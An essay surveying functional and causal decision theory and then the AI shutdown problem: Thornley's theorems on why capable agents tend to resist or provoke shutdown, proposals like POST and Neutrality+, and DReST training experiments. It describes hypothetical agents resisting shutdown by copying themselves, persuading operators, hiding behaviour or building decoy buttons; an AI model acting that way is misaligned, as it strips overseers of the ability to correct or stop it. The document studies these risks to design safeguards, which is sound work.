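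Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they reject the premise that choosing a causally dominated option is never rational. In their counterexample, an agent presses a white or a black button with either hand and gets the contents of the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expects the agent not to choose and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but she predicts the colour correctly 90% of the time when the agent uses its right hand and only 50% of the time when it uses its left.

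Pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, whatever the boxes hold, so using the left hand is causally dominated. But right-handers average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while left-handers average 0.5 × $100 = $50. The room holds the same $105 for everyone, so a difference in the money available can't explain why right-handers get less.

Spencer and Wells therefore rely on a narrower principle. Roughly, an agent should take an option if it can know that the option would in fact leave it best off, and would still know this after deciding on it. Newcomb's agent can know this about taking both boxes. The button-presser can't, because settling on either button gives it reason to think the money is in the other box. The agent in the Mount Olympus case from *Cheating Death in Damascus* can't either, because neither city looks best once the agent has settled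 on it. The narrower principle supports two-boxing without ruling out pressing with the left hand or climbing Mount Olympus.

### Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb

Guaranteed Payoffs is even more modest, because it applies only when the agent is certain of every option's payoff. MacAskill argues that such cases require no theory of expected utility, since you should just take the option with the highest payoff. CDT and EDT agents both do this, which makes the principle harder to dismiss as a bias toward CDT, but an FDT agent violates it in MacAskill's Bomb case.

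You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which box you would choose, and she put a bomb in Left if and only if she expected you to take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

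Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing *B* dollars.

| When the agent calculates | Expected cost of taking Left | Expected cost of taking Right |
|---|---|---|
| Before observing anything | 10⁻²⁴ × *B* | $100 |
| After seeing the bomb | *B* | $100 |

An agent whose policy is to take Left will find a bomb there only if the predictor errs. Before the agent observes anything, that policy is better if 10⁻²⁴ × *B* is less than $100, where *B* is the loss from dying. This holds for any *B* below $10²⁶, about a trillion times the world's yearly economic output. After seeing the bomb, the agent can pay $100 or lose *B*, so Right is better for anyone who would pay $100 to stay alive. An FDT agent still follows the earlier calculation and takes Left.

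One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything. MacAskill answers that we could write a similar principle for near-certainty. Someone who was only 99% sure that the bomb would go off should still pay the $100.

The assumption of certainty in the earlier calculation matters more. One commenter on MacAskill's essay remarked that anyone in this situation is probably misinformed about the predictor. Suppose the agent initially gives a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is a fraud who plants bombs on the toss of a coin. A policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of about 0.0000005 × *B*, because a fraud would plant a bomb half the time. That is less than the $100 cost of taking Right only if *B* is below $200 million. An FDT agent that values its life more highly than that, and has this much doubt about the predictor, will take Right. This doesn't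 save FDT from MacAskill's objection, which concerns an agent with no such doubts. But a real system would seldom have grounds to act as the FDT agent does in Bomb, because nobody could establish an error rate of 10⁻²⁴.

### Which calculation counts

Demski denies that the FDT agent does badly in Bomb, because the two sides disagree about what maximising utility means. Judged by the probabilities that define the problem, CDT and EDT agents fail, since they pay $100 when they could almost certainly have paid nothing. Demski compares the agent that burns to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour and happens to lose. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a point-by-point answer to MacAskill, quotes a similar comparison with people whose plane crashes, whom we don't call foolish for boarding.

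The agent in Bomb can still escape for $100, whereas the gambler can't take back the bet and the passengers can't get off the plane. The agent is more like a passenger on a falling plane who refuses a $100 parachute. A defender of FDT would add that planes hardly ever fall when they carry people who would refuse the parachute. The two sides' original disagreement is about whether that should matter to someone whose plane is already falling.

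Demski argues for judging from the earlier point because a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and we should score agents across everything that could have happened on the way. If MacAskill had written only that Left is fatal and Right costs $100, an FDT agent would take Right. CDT and EDT agents treat that bare problem and Bomb as the same, but FDT agents don't, because in Bomb the agent's policy affected whether there would be a bomb.

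Schwarz would score theories by how well they do across a wide range of problems, no matter how those problems came about. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. Schwarz admits to having no proof that this is the better test, and says of the $1 blackmailer that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. That seems right. The case for act-level requirements depends heavily on how obvious the verdict in Bomb is, and most people do find it obvious. (Some of the disagreement may be about what the theories are for, since Bentham's Bulldog denies that decision theory is about programming AI, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recasts taking Left as keeping a commitment.)

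### What an act-level agent gives up

Another commenter on MacAskill's essay argued that Guaranteed Payoffs has a drawback even when the stakes are low. In the example, a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, staking two dollars for every dollar you stake. Nobody can enforce the bet, so you can back out if you lose. If you win, she pays only if she predicted that you would have paid after losing. The bet has no other effect on your life.

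An agent that pays its losses wins $2 half the time and loses $1 half the time, so it gains $0.50 per bet on average. An agent bound by Guaranteed Payoffs won't pay, because once it has lost, it knows for certain that paying would cost $1 and backing out would cost nothing. The predictor foresees this and doesn't pay when the agent wins, so the agent gains nothing. If a company sent out 1,000 such agents to make one bet each, it would miss out on about $500.

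This case has the same structure as the counterfactual mugging, but it is harder to dismiss as far-fetched because people often make deals that depend on trust. A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can accept the arithmetic and point out that the principle lets an agent bind itself beforehand. The agent could hand its dollar to a third party before the toss, which would cause the predictor to pay if the agent wins. The agent should be willing to spend up to $0.50 on this arrangement. Schwarz's method of changing what the agent wants would also work if the agent minded breaking its word more than losing $1. Either remedy has to be in place before the deal.

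A reader put a more practical case to Schwarz. An airliner has three identical autopilots and follows the majority. Flying on with only one working autopilot is too risky, so if two fail, the third should divert to the nearest airport. Each autopilot can reason that if the other two are working, they will agree and its own command won't matter, and if they have failed, it should divert. Three CDT autopilots that reasoned this way would divert on every flight.

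The reasoning is fragile, because if one of the other autopilots has failed, the remaining two have to agree for the plane to fly on. But Schwarz found a version with three human pilots "at first glance, perplexing", and thought it was a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up. He suggests having each autopilot decide as if the others weren't there. That would solve the problem without changing the decision theory, provided the designer notices the problem in time.

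### Whether you might be the simulation

The predictor in Bomb works by simulating you, and some defenders of FDT say you can't be sure you aren't the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real you $100.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, points out that this depends on what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees an empty Left box and therefore takes Left, an agent that sees a bomb knows that it is real and that the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes. An updateless agent will pay the $100 in this version, because the policy "take Left unless there is a bomb in it" costs $100 in one case out of 10²⁴ and nothing otherwise. The difficulty arises only if the simulation also sees a bomb, because the agent then can't tell whether it is the simulation.

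Even in that version, the thought alone doesn't justify Left. Take a causal agent that cares only about what happens to the real chooser, whether or not it is that chooser. If it expects to take Right on seeing a bomb, then the simulation and the real chooser will both see one, and the agent should think it equally likely to be either. Switching to Left would save $100 if it is the simulation and cause a death if it is real, so it stays with Right. If it expects to take Left, the real chooser will almost never see a bomb, so the agent should be almost sure that it is the simulation, and it stays with Left. Both choices are stable, and although Left has better results on average, causal reasoning alone doesn't select it. Cooper and colleagues' more general result has the same limitation.

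Bentham's Bulldog gives two reasons to reject the idea altogether. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case anyone who is conscious knows they are real. Second, decision theorists generally assume that the agent is self-interested, and a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care about the person outside. Schwarz gave a similar answer when a reader passed on the suggestion that the person with the blackmail letter might be merely hypothetical, saying he was sure he was real and that no choice could change that.

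The stipulation about consciousness may not be possible. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction requires simulating the chooser's thoughts. He adds that the simulation will be conscious if functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, is true. A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ cases would then have to create someone who might wonder whether they are real.

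The point about self-interest is stronger, but it applies better to humans than to machines. Wei Dai explains that an updateless agent ranks whole histories of the world, and those histories contain no marker for "me", so the agent has to care about its copies as much as about itself. A human may care specifically about the person now looking at the bomb. Updateless choice can't accommodate that preference, and Wei Dai accepts that Right is the intuitively correct answer for such a person. Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. Wei Dai agreed, but said the person could answer that they had made no such commitment.

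Wei Dai sees no point in giving an AI self-centred values, and this objection to updateless choice wouldn't apply to an AI without them. Bomb is also much less disturbing for such an AI, because *B* is then whatever its owner loses when one copy burns. A company with many copies might sensibly accept losing one machine in 10²⁴ to save $100 on each of the others. Programs also have more reason than people to suspect that they are in a simulation, since their builders routinely test them on invented situations.

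### Whether FDT gives definite advice

Other objections concern whether anyone could implement FDT. MacAskill calls it a "promissory note" because Yudkowsky and Soares haven't explained how to work out what depends on an agent's decision procedure.

An FDT agent has to consider what would follow if its procedure gave a different output. Because the procedure is a mathematical function, this means supposing something mathematically false, such as that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. When MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world in which that sum comes out differently, he arrives at one with no atoms or electrons, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. Schwarz notes that mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it, and then accept whatever follows, including contradictions. Anything at all follows from a contradiction. An FDT agent that reasoned in the same way could conclude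 that if it two-boxed, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't help either, because it requires an agent that is certain of some statements to be certain of everything that follows from them. An agent breaks this rule if it supposes that its procedure gives an output it doesn't give while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, because the arithmetic implies that the supposition is false.

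Bentham's Bulldog asks how a change in one procedure would carry over to a similar one, such as from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7. One could use the probability that the other system cooperates given that yours does. But that would turn FDT into an updateless version of EDT, and FDT's followers would then refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as EDT's mistake.

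Demski agrees that this is a grave difficulty. Part of the answer may come from logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. So far, Demski and others have been able to use it only to define something closer to EDT. Demski also mentions modal UDT, a toy model in which a deterministic agent compares its options by what it can prove about them. This is some evidence that the idea is coherent in a simple setting, but modal UDT isn't a method for building a planner.

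An FDT agent also has to know which other systems are running its procedure, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign where ours has none and omits it where ours has one. If people in that country read the sign as we do, their calculator computes the negative of the answer. If they use the sign to mean "positive", it computes the same answer as ours in a different notation. Nothing inside the machine determines which of these it is doing. Most accounts of computation also imply that any physical process runs many programs at once. If some part of the US economy happened to run an FDT agent's procedure, the agent would have to suppose that the economy would change along with its choice.

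*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both calculators contain a part that works out the answer, and the foreign one then changes the sign, so both depend on the same function however people read the display. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog cites the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation, and thinks it would count the two calculators as running the same algorithm with different labels. Demski argues that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations a physical system carries out, but accepts that a good account of them must not imply that the economy runs the agent's procedure.

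Builders have less reason to worry about the calculators than about systems that are merely similar. Two running copies of the same model have the same procedure on any sensible account. Nobody has an equally clear way to tell whether a system shares its procedure with a successor model, a competitor's model, or a person who forecasts its behaviour from a summary of its past choices. Most forecasts of a deployed system's behaviour will probably come from sources like these.

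MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice would change too suddenly. Suppose some physical condition, like the lesion, causes people to one-box and also causes money to be in the box. An FDT agent ignores the correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose the condition affects the box through a person who examines the condition and fills the box accordingly. If her method gradually becomes more sophisticated until she is a full predictor, a tiny change must at some point switch the FDT agent from two boxes to one. MacAskill finds this very implausible.

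*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that what matters is whether the forecast and the choice depend on the same function, not how much the process resembles an agent. A forecast based only on the physical condition doesn't depend on the same function as the choice. Demski answers that all decision theories have sudden switches. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a small change can reverse the recommendation.

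But when that happens, the two acts are almost equally good, so little depends on which one the agent picks. MacAskill's switch would take an agent from thinking two-boxing $1,000 better to thinking one-boxing up to $979,000 better. One way to avoid this is to let dependence come in degrees. Let *k* be the amount by which the chance of a full box would rise if the agent's procedure output "one box" instead of "two". One-boxing is then better if

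$$k \times \$1{,}000{,}000 > \$1{,}000$$

which means that *k* is above 0.1%. As the forecaster improves, *k* rises smoothly, and at the point where the agent switches, the two choices are worth the same.

This fits what the theory's supporters have said. Yudkowsky and Soares think an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without removing it. Demski imagines that one in ten Scots read a fairy tale as a child that influences how they choose, so an agent who also read it could treat their choices as partly tied to its own. But we still need a way to measure *k* without conditional probabilities, which brings back the problem of impossible suppositions.

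Bentham's Bulldog tests the same distinction with two predictors. A certain gene goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time. The first predictor checks for the gene. The second simulates the agent, and her simulation errs in exactly the cases where the gene misleads. Each puts $3,000 in the opaque box if she expects one-boxing. According to Bentham's Bulldog, an FDT agent two-boxes with the first predictor and one-boxes with the second, even though they always make the same prediction. The example appears in the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post but not on the blogger's own site.

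A defender could ask whether the forecasts would still agree if the agent's procedure gave a different output. If they would, the simulation only tracks the gene, and an FDT agent takes both boxes with either predictor. If they wouldn't, only the simulating predictor's forecast depends on the agent's choice, which is a reason to treat the two predictors differently.

Some defenders of FDT respond that causal decision theorists have a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent also imagines something impossible, its body taking one box while its decision procedure still outputs "both". Schwarz replies that when causalists ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine a situation in which its procedure outputs "one box" too. Demski argued more broadly that physics is mathematics, so supposing a different physical event means supposing different mathematics. Another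 commenter pointed out that we can describe a physical system mathematically and then ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed. Demski accepted this and withdrew the argument.

People with no stake in FDT have also found problems with causal counterfactuals. Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that if our choices might be predetermined, we have to consider combinations of acts and circumstances that contradict each other, and that we can't assign sensible utilities to these combinations. Yet the reasoning that supports two-boxing gives them some probability. This problem is hard to ignore for a deterministic program, because its code and input fix its choices. Sjölander complains that decision theorists treat causal diagrams as informal aids, and proposes basing decision theory on structural equation models, which use an equation to describe how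 each variable depends on its causes. Causal counterfactuals are nevertheless much better developed than the ones FDT requires, because statisticians already use these models to estimate the effects of interventions.

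## The case for putting safety conditions above coherence

The conditions compared so far help an agent get what it wants, but they do nothing for the people who run it. An agent could turn down every swindle, keep to all its plans and never knowingly take a worse option, and still disable its off switch, because it can't achieve anything once it is off.

Some researchers therefore think that a designer should first decide how the agent must behave towards its operators, and then keep only the coherence conditions compatible with that behaviour. Coherence conditions require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another. Transitivity, for instance, forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. On this view, a designer may drop such a condition as long as the agent stays useful without it.

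### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted agents that would tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off, and would not deceive or manipulate those programmers. The agents should also tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve people's ability to correct the system as it changes. The paper's theorems show, roughly, that an agent that maximises expected utility often has an incentive to stop people from pressing its off switch, or to get them to press it.

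Thornley works on a narrower version, in which the agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last requirement rules out a program that does nothing, which would satisfy the other two. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, poses no problem, because it doesn't know that anyone can switch it off and couldn't stop them if it did. The problem arises with agents that know about the button and can interfere, for example by copying themselves to another server or persuading their operators not to press it.

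An agent that always did what we wanted would shut down whenever we wanted. Thornley thinks we may not manage to build one, and is looking for a safeguard that works even if we fail.

### Why a competent agent reaches for the button

Suppose an agent researches facts for us. It thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button tonight if it doesn't interfere. It could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90% without changing anything else.

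Thornley proves that if the agent prefers what happens with the button unpressed to what happens with it pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause it. The proof assumes six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
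- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its options now.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent cares about what follows from tampering with the button, and not about the tampering itself.
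- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** if the agent is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.

Suppose the agent expects to find 10 facts if it keeps running and 4 if someone presses the button. It can prevent the press, leave the button alone, or cause the press. Backward Induction implies that it treats these actions as gambles between the two futures, and the two indifference conditions imply that it cares only about how the odds differ. Better Chances then implies that it chooses the best odds of finding 10 facts, so it tries to prevent the press. An agent that maximises the expected number of facts would make the same choice (the expected numbers are 9.4, 7 and 4.6, respectively), but the proof doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

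This matters only if the agent cares whether anyone presses the button. Thornley's next theorem shows why it is hard to build an agent that doesn't care. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Suppose an agent will find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. Suppose it is also indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one. It prefers 3 facts in a long life to 2 in a long life, so by Transitivity it also prefers 3 in a long life to 3 in a short one. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, so the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them.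 A useful agent has to care how many facts it finds, and if its preferences are also complete, it will nearly always care which of the two lives it gets.

Tampering takes time and energy, so the agent might still decide it isn't worth the trouble. The last theorem is about how much time and energy the agent will spend on it. The theorem keeps Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, and adds that two lives are equally good if the agent achieves the same at every step in both and they end at the same time. It also assumes that the agent is somewhat patient, meaning it will sometimes accept less now to get more later.

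A patient research agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Suppose it is indifferent between finding 50 facts today and then shutting down, and finding 50 today and then staying on tomorrow but finding nothing. Then by Transitivity it would rather find nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than find 50 today and shut down, so it will give up 50 facts to stay on. If it preferred to be off, the same reasoning would show that it will give up facts to get someone to press the shutdown button. The more patient the agent, the more facts it will give up, and impatient agents are less useful.

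### Which condition to drop

An agent certain to leave the shutdown button alone must violate at least one condition in each theorem that would otherwise apply to it. Thornley looks for a solution by considering which conditions an agent could violate. Dropping some of them looks hopeless, because an agent without Backward Induction can't think even one step ahead, and one without Better Chances can hardly act sensibly under uncertainty.

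Thornley has two doubts about the natural idea of training the agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. The aversion may be too narrow, because an agent that learned not to block a person's hand might still hide its behaviour, build a decoy button or persuade the person not to press the real one. It may also be too weak if the agent encounters a larger prize in deployment than any it saw in training.

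Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that the agent always values shutting down exactly as much as carrying on, which violates Option Set Independence. *Corrigibility* objects that such an agent acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button, and so has no reason to keep its ability to shut down in working order. Designers could instead make the agent impatient by rewarding early results more than late ones. This makes the agent less willing to sacrifice early results in order to tamper with the button, but it also makes the agent less useful, and the designer would need to know that tampering always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent will accept.

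Completeness is the condition that Thornley went on to explore removing.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between two options only by being indifferent, and a slight improvement to either option will make the agent prefer it. An agent with incomplete preferences can have no preference between learning 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, and still have none if the long life offers 5 facts instead.

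Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose training agents to have gaps of this kind between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. Their condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, which makes it useful, and no preference between any two of different lengths.

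"Preference" here refers to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. An agent that satisfies POST and can foresee everything picks a trajectory length by chance, then does as well as possible within that length.

This sounds alarming, since an agent that chooses at random between long and short lives might also choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Thornley and colleagues answer that a deployed agent never knows for certain how long it will run. If it resists, someone might still switch it off early, and if it doesn't, it might keep running because nobody presses the button. Both options are therefore lotteries over the same possible lengths with different odds, and POST doesn't determine how the agent chooses between such lotteries.

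To fill the gap, they add assumptions that they expect any competent agent to meet. The most important is "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts", which says that an agent happy to let a coin decide between two options won't give anything up to bias the coin. An agent that satisfies POST is happy to let chance decide how long it lives, so it won't give anything up to change the odds. They call this property neutrality.

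Suppose the research agent can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it finds 10 facts today and has a 10% chance of still running tomorrow, when it would find 20 more. If it resists, it finds only 9 facts today because resisting takes time, but it has a 90% chance of still running tomorrow and finding the 20.

| | Facts if it shuts down tonight | Facts if it runs on tomorrow | Expected facts |
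|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Resist shutdown | 9 | 29 | 27 |

An agent that maximises expected facts resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time, finds that allowing shutdown yields one more fact at each length, and allows it. This argument assumes that resisting is worse at some length and better at none. That is reasonable for deliberate resistance, since the effort could nearly always have gone into the task. A neutral agent could still block its operators' access to the shutdown button by accident, for instance by filling the room with equipment it needs.

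### From neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose the agent can either spend today building an index, which would let it find 50 facts tomorrow but none today, or search in the ordinary way and find 10 facts today and 20 tomorrow. If it shuts down tonight, ordinary search is better, 10 facts to 0. If it keeps running through tomorrow, the index is better, 50 facts to 30. Neither option is better in both cases, so a useful agent needs some other way to decide.

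Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the stronger condition that POST implies when combined with further assumptions. Suppose that a lottery *X* gives some probability to each of *n* possible lengths, and let *u*ᵢ(*X*) be its expected utility given that the agent's life has the *i*-th of those lengths. The lottery's score is

$$S(X) = u_1(X) + u_2(X) + \dots + u_n(X)$$

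An agent satisfies Neutrality+ if, between any two lotteries that cover the same lengths, it always chooses the one with the higher score.

An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out. If utility is the number of facts, the index scores 0 + 50 = 50 and the search scores 10 + 30 = 40, so the agent builds the index. It would do so even if it were nearly sure that someone would switch it off tonight. A designer who dislikes this can train the agent to value a given gain more at some lengths than at others.

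Cullen and colleagues compare such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. That person would still save for retirement but wouldn't bother to wear a seat belt.

The same feature leaves a gap in the safeguard. *Corrigibility* includes a tendency to repair a broken shutdown button among its requirements for agents. A neutral agent won't use resources to repair the button merely to keep early shutdown possible, for the same reason it won't use them for sabotage. The designer would have to make the agent value working buttons directly, which brings back the difficulty of training a sufficiently general attitude towards buttons.

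### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Dropping Completeness seems to expose the agent to exploitation. An agent that holds A may accept an offer to swap it for B, which it doesn't rank against A. It may then accept an offer to swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A that it doesn't rank against B either. It would end up with A−, even though it prefers A and could have kept it. For the research agent, A could be a long life with 3 facts, B a short life with 2, and A− a long life with 2.

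Whether the agent accepts both swaps depends on how it handles a series of choices. A myopic agent treats each offer as if it were the only one. If it chooses at random whenever it has no preference, it accepts both a quarter of the time.

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and takes that into account now. If it is certain that it would accept the second swap, it recognises the first as a trade of A for A− and refuses. But an agent with no preference between B and A− may be unable to predict its own choice. It then sees the first swap as a trade of A for a gamble between B and A−, and accepting that gamble need not violate its preferences.

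A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. It can keep A, swap A for B and stop, or swap again and end with A−. Because A− is worse than A, the agent rules out the last plan and follows either of the others. If it has swapped A for B, it refuses to swap B for A−, even though it would be willing to do so if it had started with B.

In a 2023 essay on "invulnerable" incomplete preferences, Sami Petersen turned this idea into a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, which Clifton and DiGiovanni's agent uses. At the start, the agent permits itself only plans that no other available plan beats, and at each later step it continues with one of those plans. Petersen proved that an agent following the rule never pursues a dominated strategy, even though its preferences remain incomplete.

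Someone who accepts act-level requirements will find it strange that the resolute agent turns down A− purely because of something it used to hold. Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that this is irrational, because the choice should depend only on what still lies ahead. A designer can concede the point and build the agent anyway, since a machine can make a plan and keep to it. The agent does need to remember what it has given up and have a policy for offers it didn't foresee, such as never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

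### Whether the gaps survive planning

The more serious worry for a designer is that planning may give the agent preferences where it had none. For example, an agent that satisfies POST might face a coin toss. On heads, it chooses between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. On tails, it chooses between a short life with 2 facts and a long life with 3. It has no preference in either case.

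Suppose the agent plans to take the long life on heads and the short life on tails. It then has an even chance of each length and finds 2 facts either way. The reverse plan gives it the same chance of each length and 3 facts either way, which is clearly better, so a resolute agent rules out the first plan. If the agent is willing to give up a fact for a longer life on heads, it therefore can't also give up a fact for a shorter life on tails. Its choices have to fit together as if it traded facts for a longer life at a single rate.

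When an agent faces many such choices at different rates of exchange, its permitted plans come to resemble those of an agent with complete preferences. If the rate it settles on is above zero, it will give up facts to live longer, which POST was supposed to prevent. Petersen calls this effect "trammelling" and argues that it need not complete the agent's preferences. In the A and B case, for example, the agent can still choose any final option that no other option beats.

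Neutrality+ answers the money-pump objection differently. It ranks any two lotteries that cover the same lengths, and a deployed agent will face only lotteries of this kind. The agent's preferences are therefore complete in practice, so there are no unranked options for a money pump to exploit. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, where they produce a ranking that gives no weight to the probability of a longer life. The agent's safety therefore depends on whether training produces that ranking.

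### Whether avoiding exploitation requires expected utility

Someone might still doubt that incomplete preferences can last, reasoning that capable AI systems will avoid exploitation and that an agent can do so only if it acts as though it maximises expected utility, which requires complete preferences. On this view, any gap in preferences that a designer trains in will close as the system improves.

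Adam Bales examines this argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) and concludes that it fails. An agent can avoid exploitation without meeting the conditions that expected utility theory imposes. The resolute agent above, for example, has incomplete preferences but never ends up with A−. A system also doesn't need to be immune to every conceivable series of offers to avoid losing money in the ones it will actually meet.

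Gustafsson argues the opposite in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which tries to defend each axiom of expected utility theory with a money pump. The pump against cyclic preferences is hard to escape, because an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants each trade and will pay for it. The pump against incomplete preferences is weaker, because the agent may accept each swap but is not required to. Gustafsson thinks it is bad enough that a series of individually permissible choices can end in a definite loss.

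That may well be right about rational preference, but Bales is asking what capable systems will do. A system that may take a losing path, but doesn't have to, can consistently avoid it. The agent loses nothing by following a tie-breaking rule, so the pressure to avoid exploitation gives it no reason to complete its preferences instead.

### The training experiments

Thornley and colleagues published their first test of the idea in December 2025. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In the main example, a run ended after 4 moves unless the agent stepped on a button that delayed the end by 4 moves. The most valuable coin the agent could reach was worth 2 without the button and 3 with it.

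They grouped the runs into series of 64 and reduced the reward whenever the agent repeated a length it had already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin was

$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here *c* is the coin's value and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the current length. *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series with that length, *i* is the position of the current run, *k* is the number of available lengths, and λ was 0.9. With two lengths, an agent on its second run has its reward multiplied by about 0.95 if it repeats the first run's length and by about 1.05 if it switches. Alternating would earn the most reward, but the agent can't tell which run it is in or what it chose before. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward picks each length with equal probability and then collects as much as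 possible. They call the method Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

They scored agents on two measures. "Neutrality" is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each equally often. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, using a simple learning algorithm and about 131,000 runs per agent.

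Cullen and colleagues then used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, and tested the networks on 200 grids with new layouts. They also trained a language model to choose among five courses of action, given written descriptions of similar grids.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, ordinary reward | 0.94 | 0.20 |
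| Simple agent, DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Neural network, DReST with PPO, unseen grids | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, DReST with A2C, unseen grids | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model, DReST | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The ordinary agents pressed the delay button almost every time. An agent that chooses one length 97 times in 100 has a neutrality of about 0.20. The simple DReST agents pressed the button about half the time and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary ones. On unseen grids, the neural networks trained with DReST were more useful than those trained with the ordinary reward, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from memorising the training grids.

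In practice, nobody will know the value of *m* for a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues tested this by leaving out the division by *m* and making the reward for one length up to ten times larger than for the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, so the agent chose each length at least 11% of the time.

These are good results for the training method, but they test only the first step of the argument. The agents chose between lengths in grids where the effect of pressing the button was certain. The safety claim concerns agents that can give up something to change their odds of shutting down, and it assumes that an agent that chooses lengths at random won't do so. Thornley and colleagues call this part of their argument somewhat speculative, and plan to test whether agents based on language models behave this way. Picking evenly between two answers to a multiple-choice question about coins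 doesn't show that a language model would refuse to give up something to change those odds.

### Whether the safeguard is needed, and what it costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theorems don't show it is hard to build an agent that would accept shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. In Thornley's setting, nobody has asked the agent to do anything. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. A human's request likewise changes the agent's situation, because it is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly. An agent that cares about human preferences won't be indifferent between respecting the request and evading it, so it violates the condition of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

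A defender of the theorems will object that this assumes the agent cares what we want, when the safeguard is meant for agents that don't. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes fail to do what we want and still care enough not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a fair point about the size of the risk, but it doesn't help a designer who can't tell which kind of agent they have trained.

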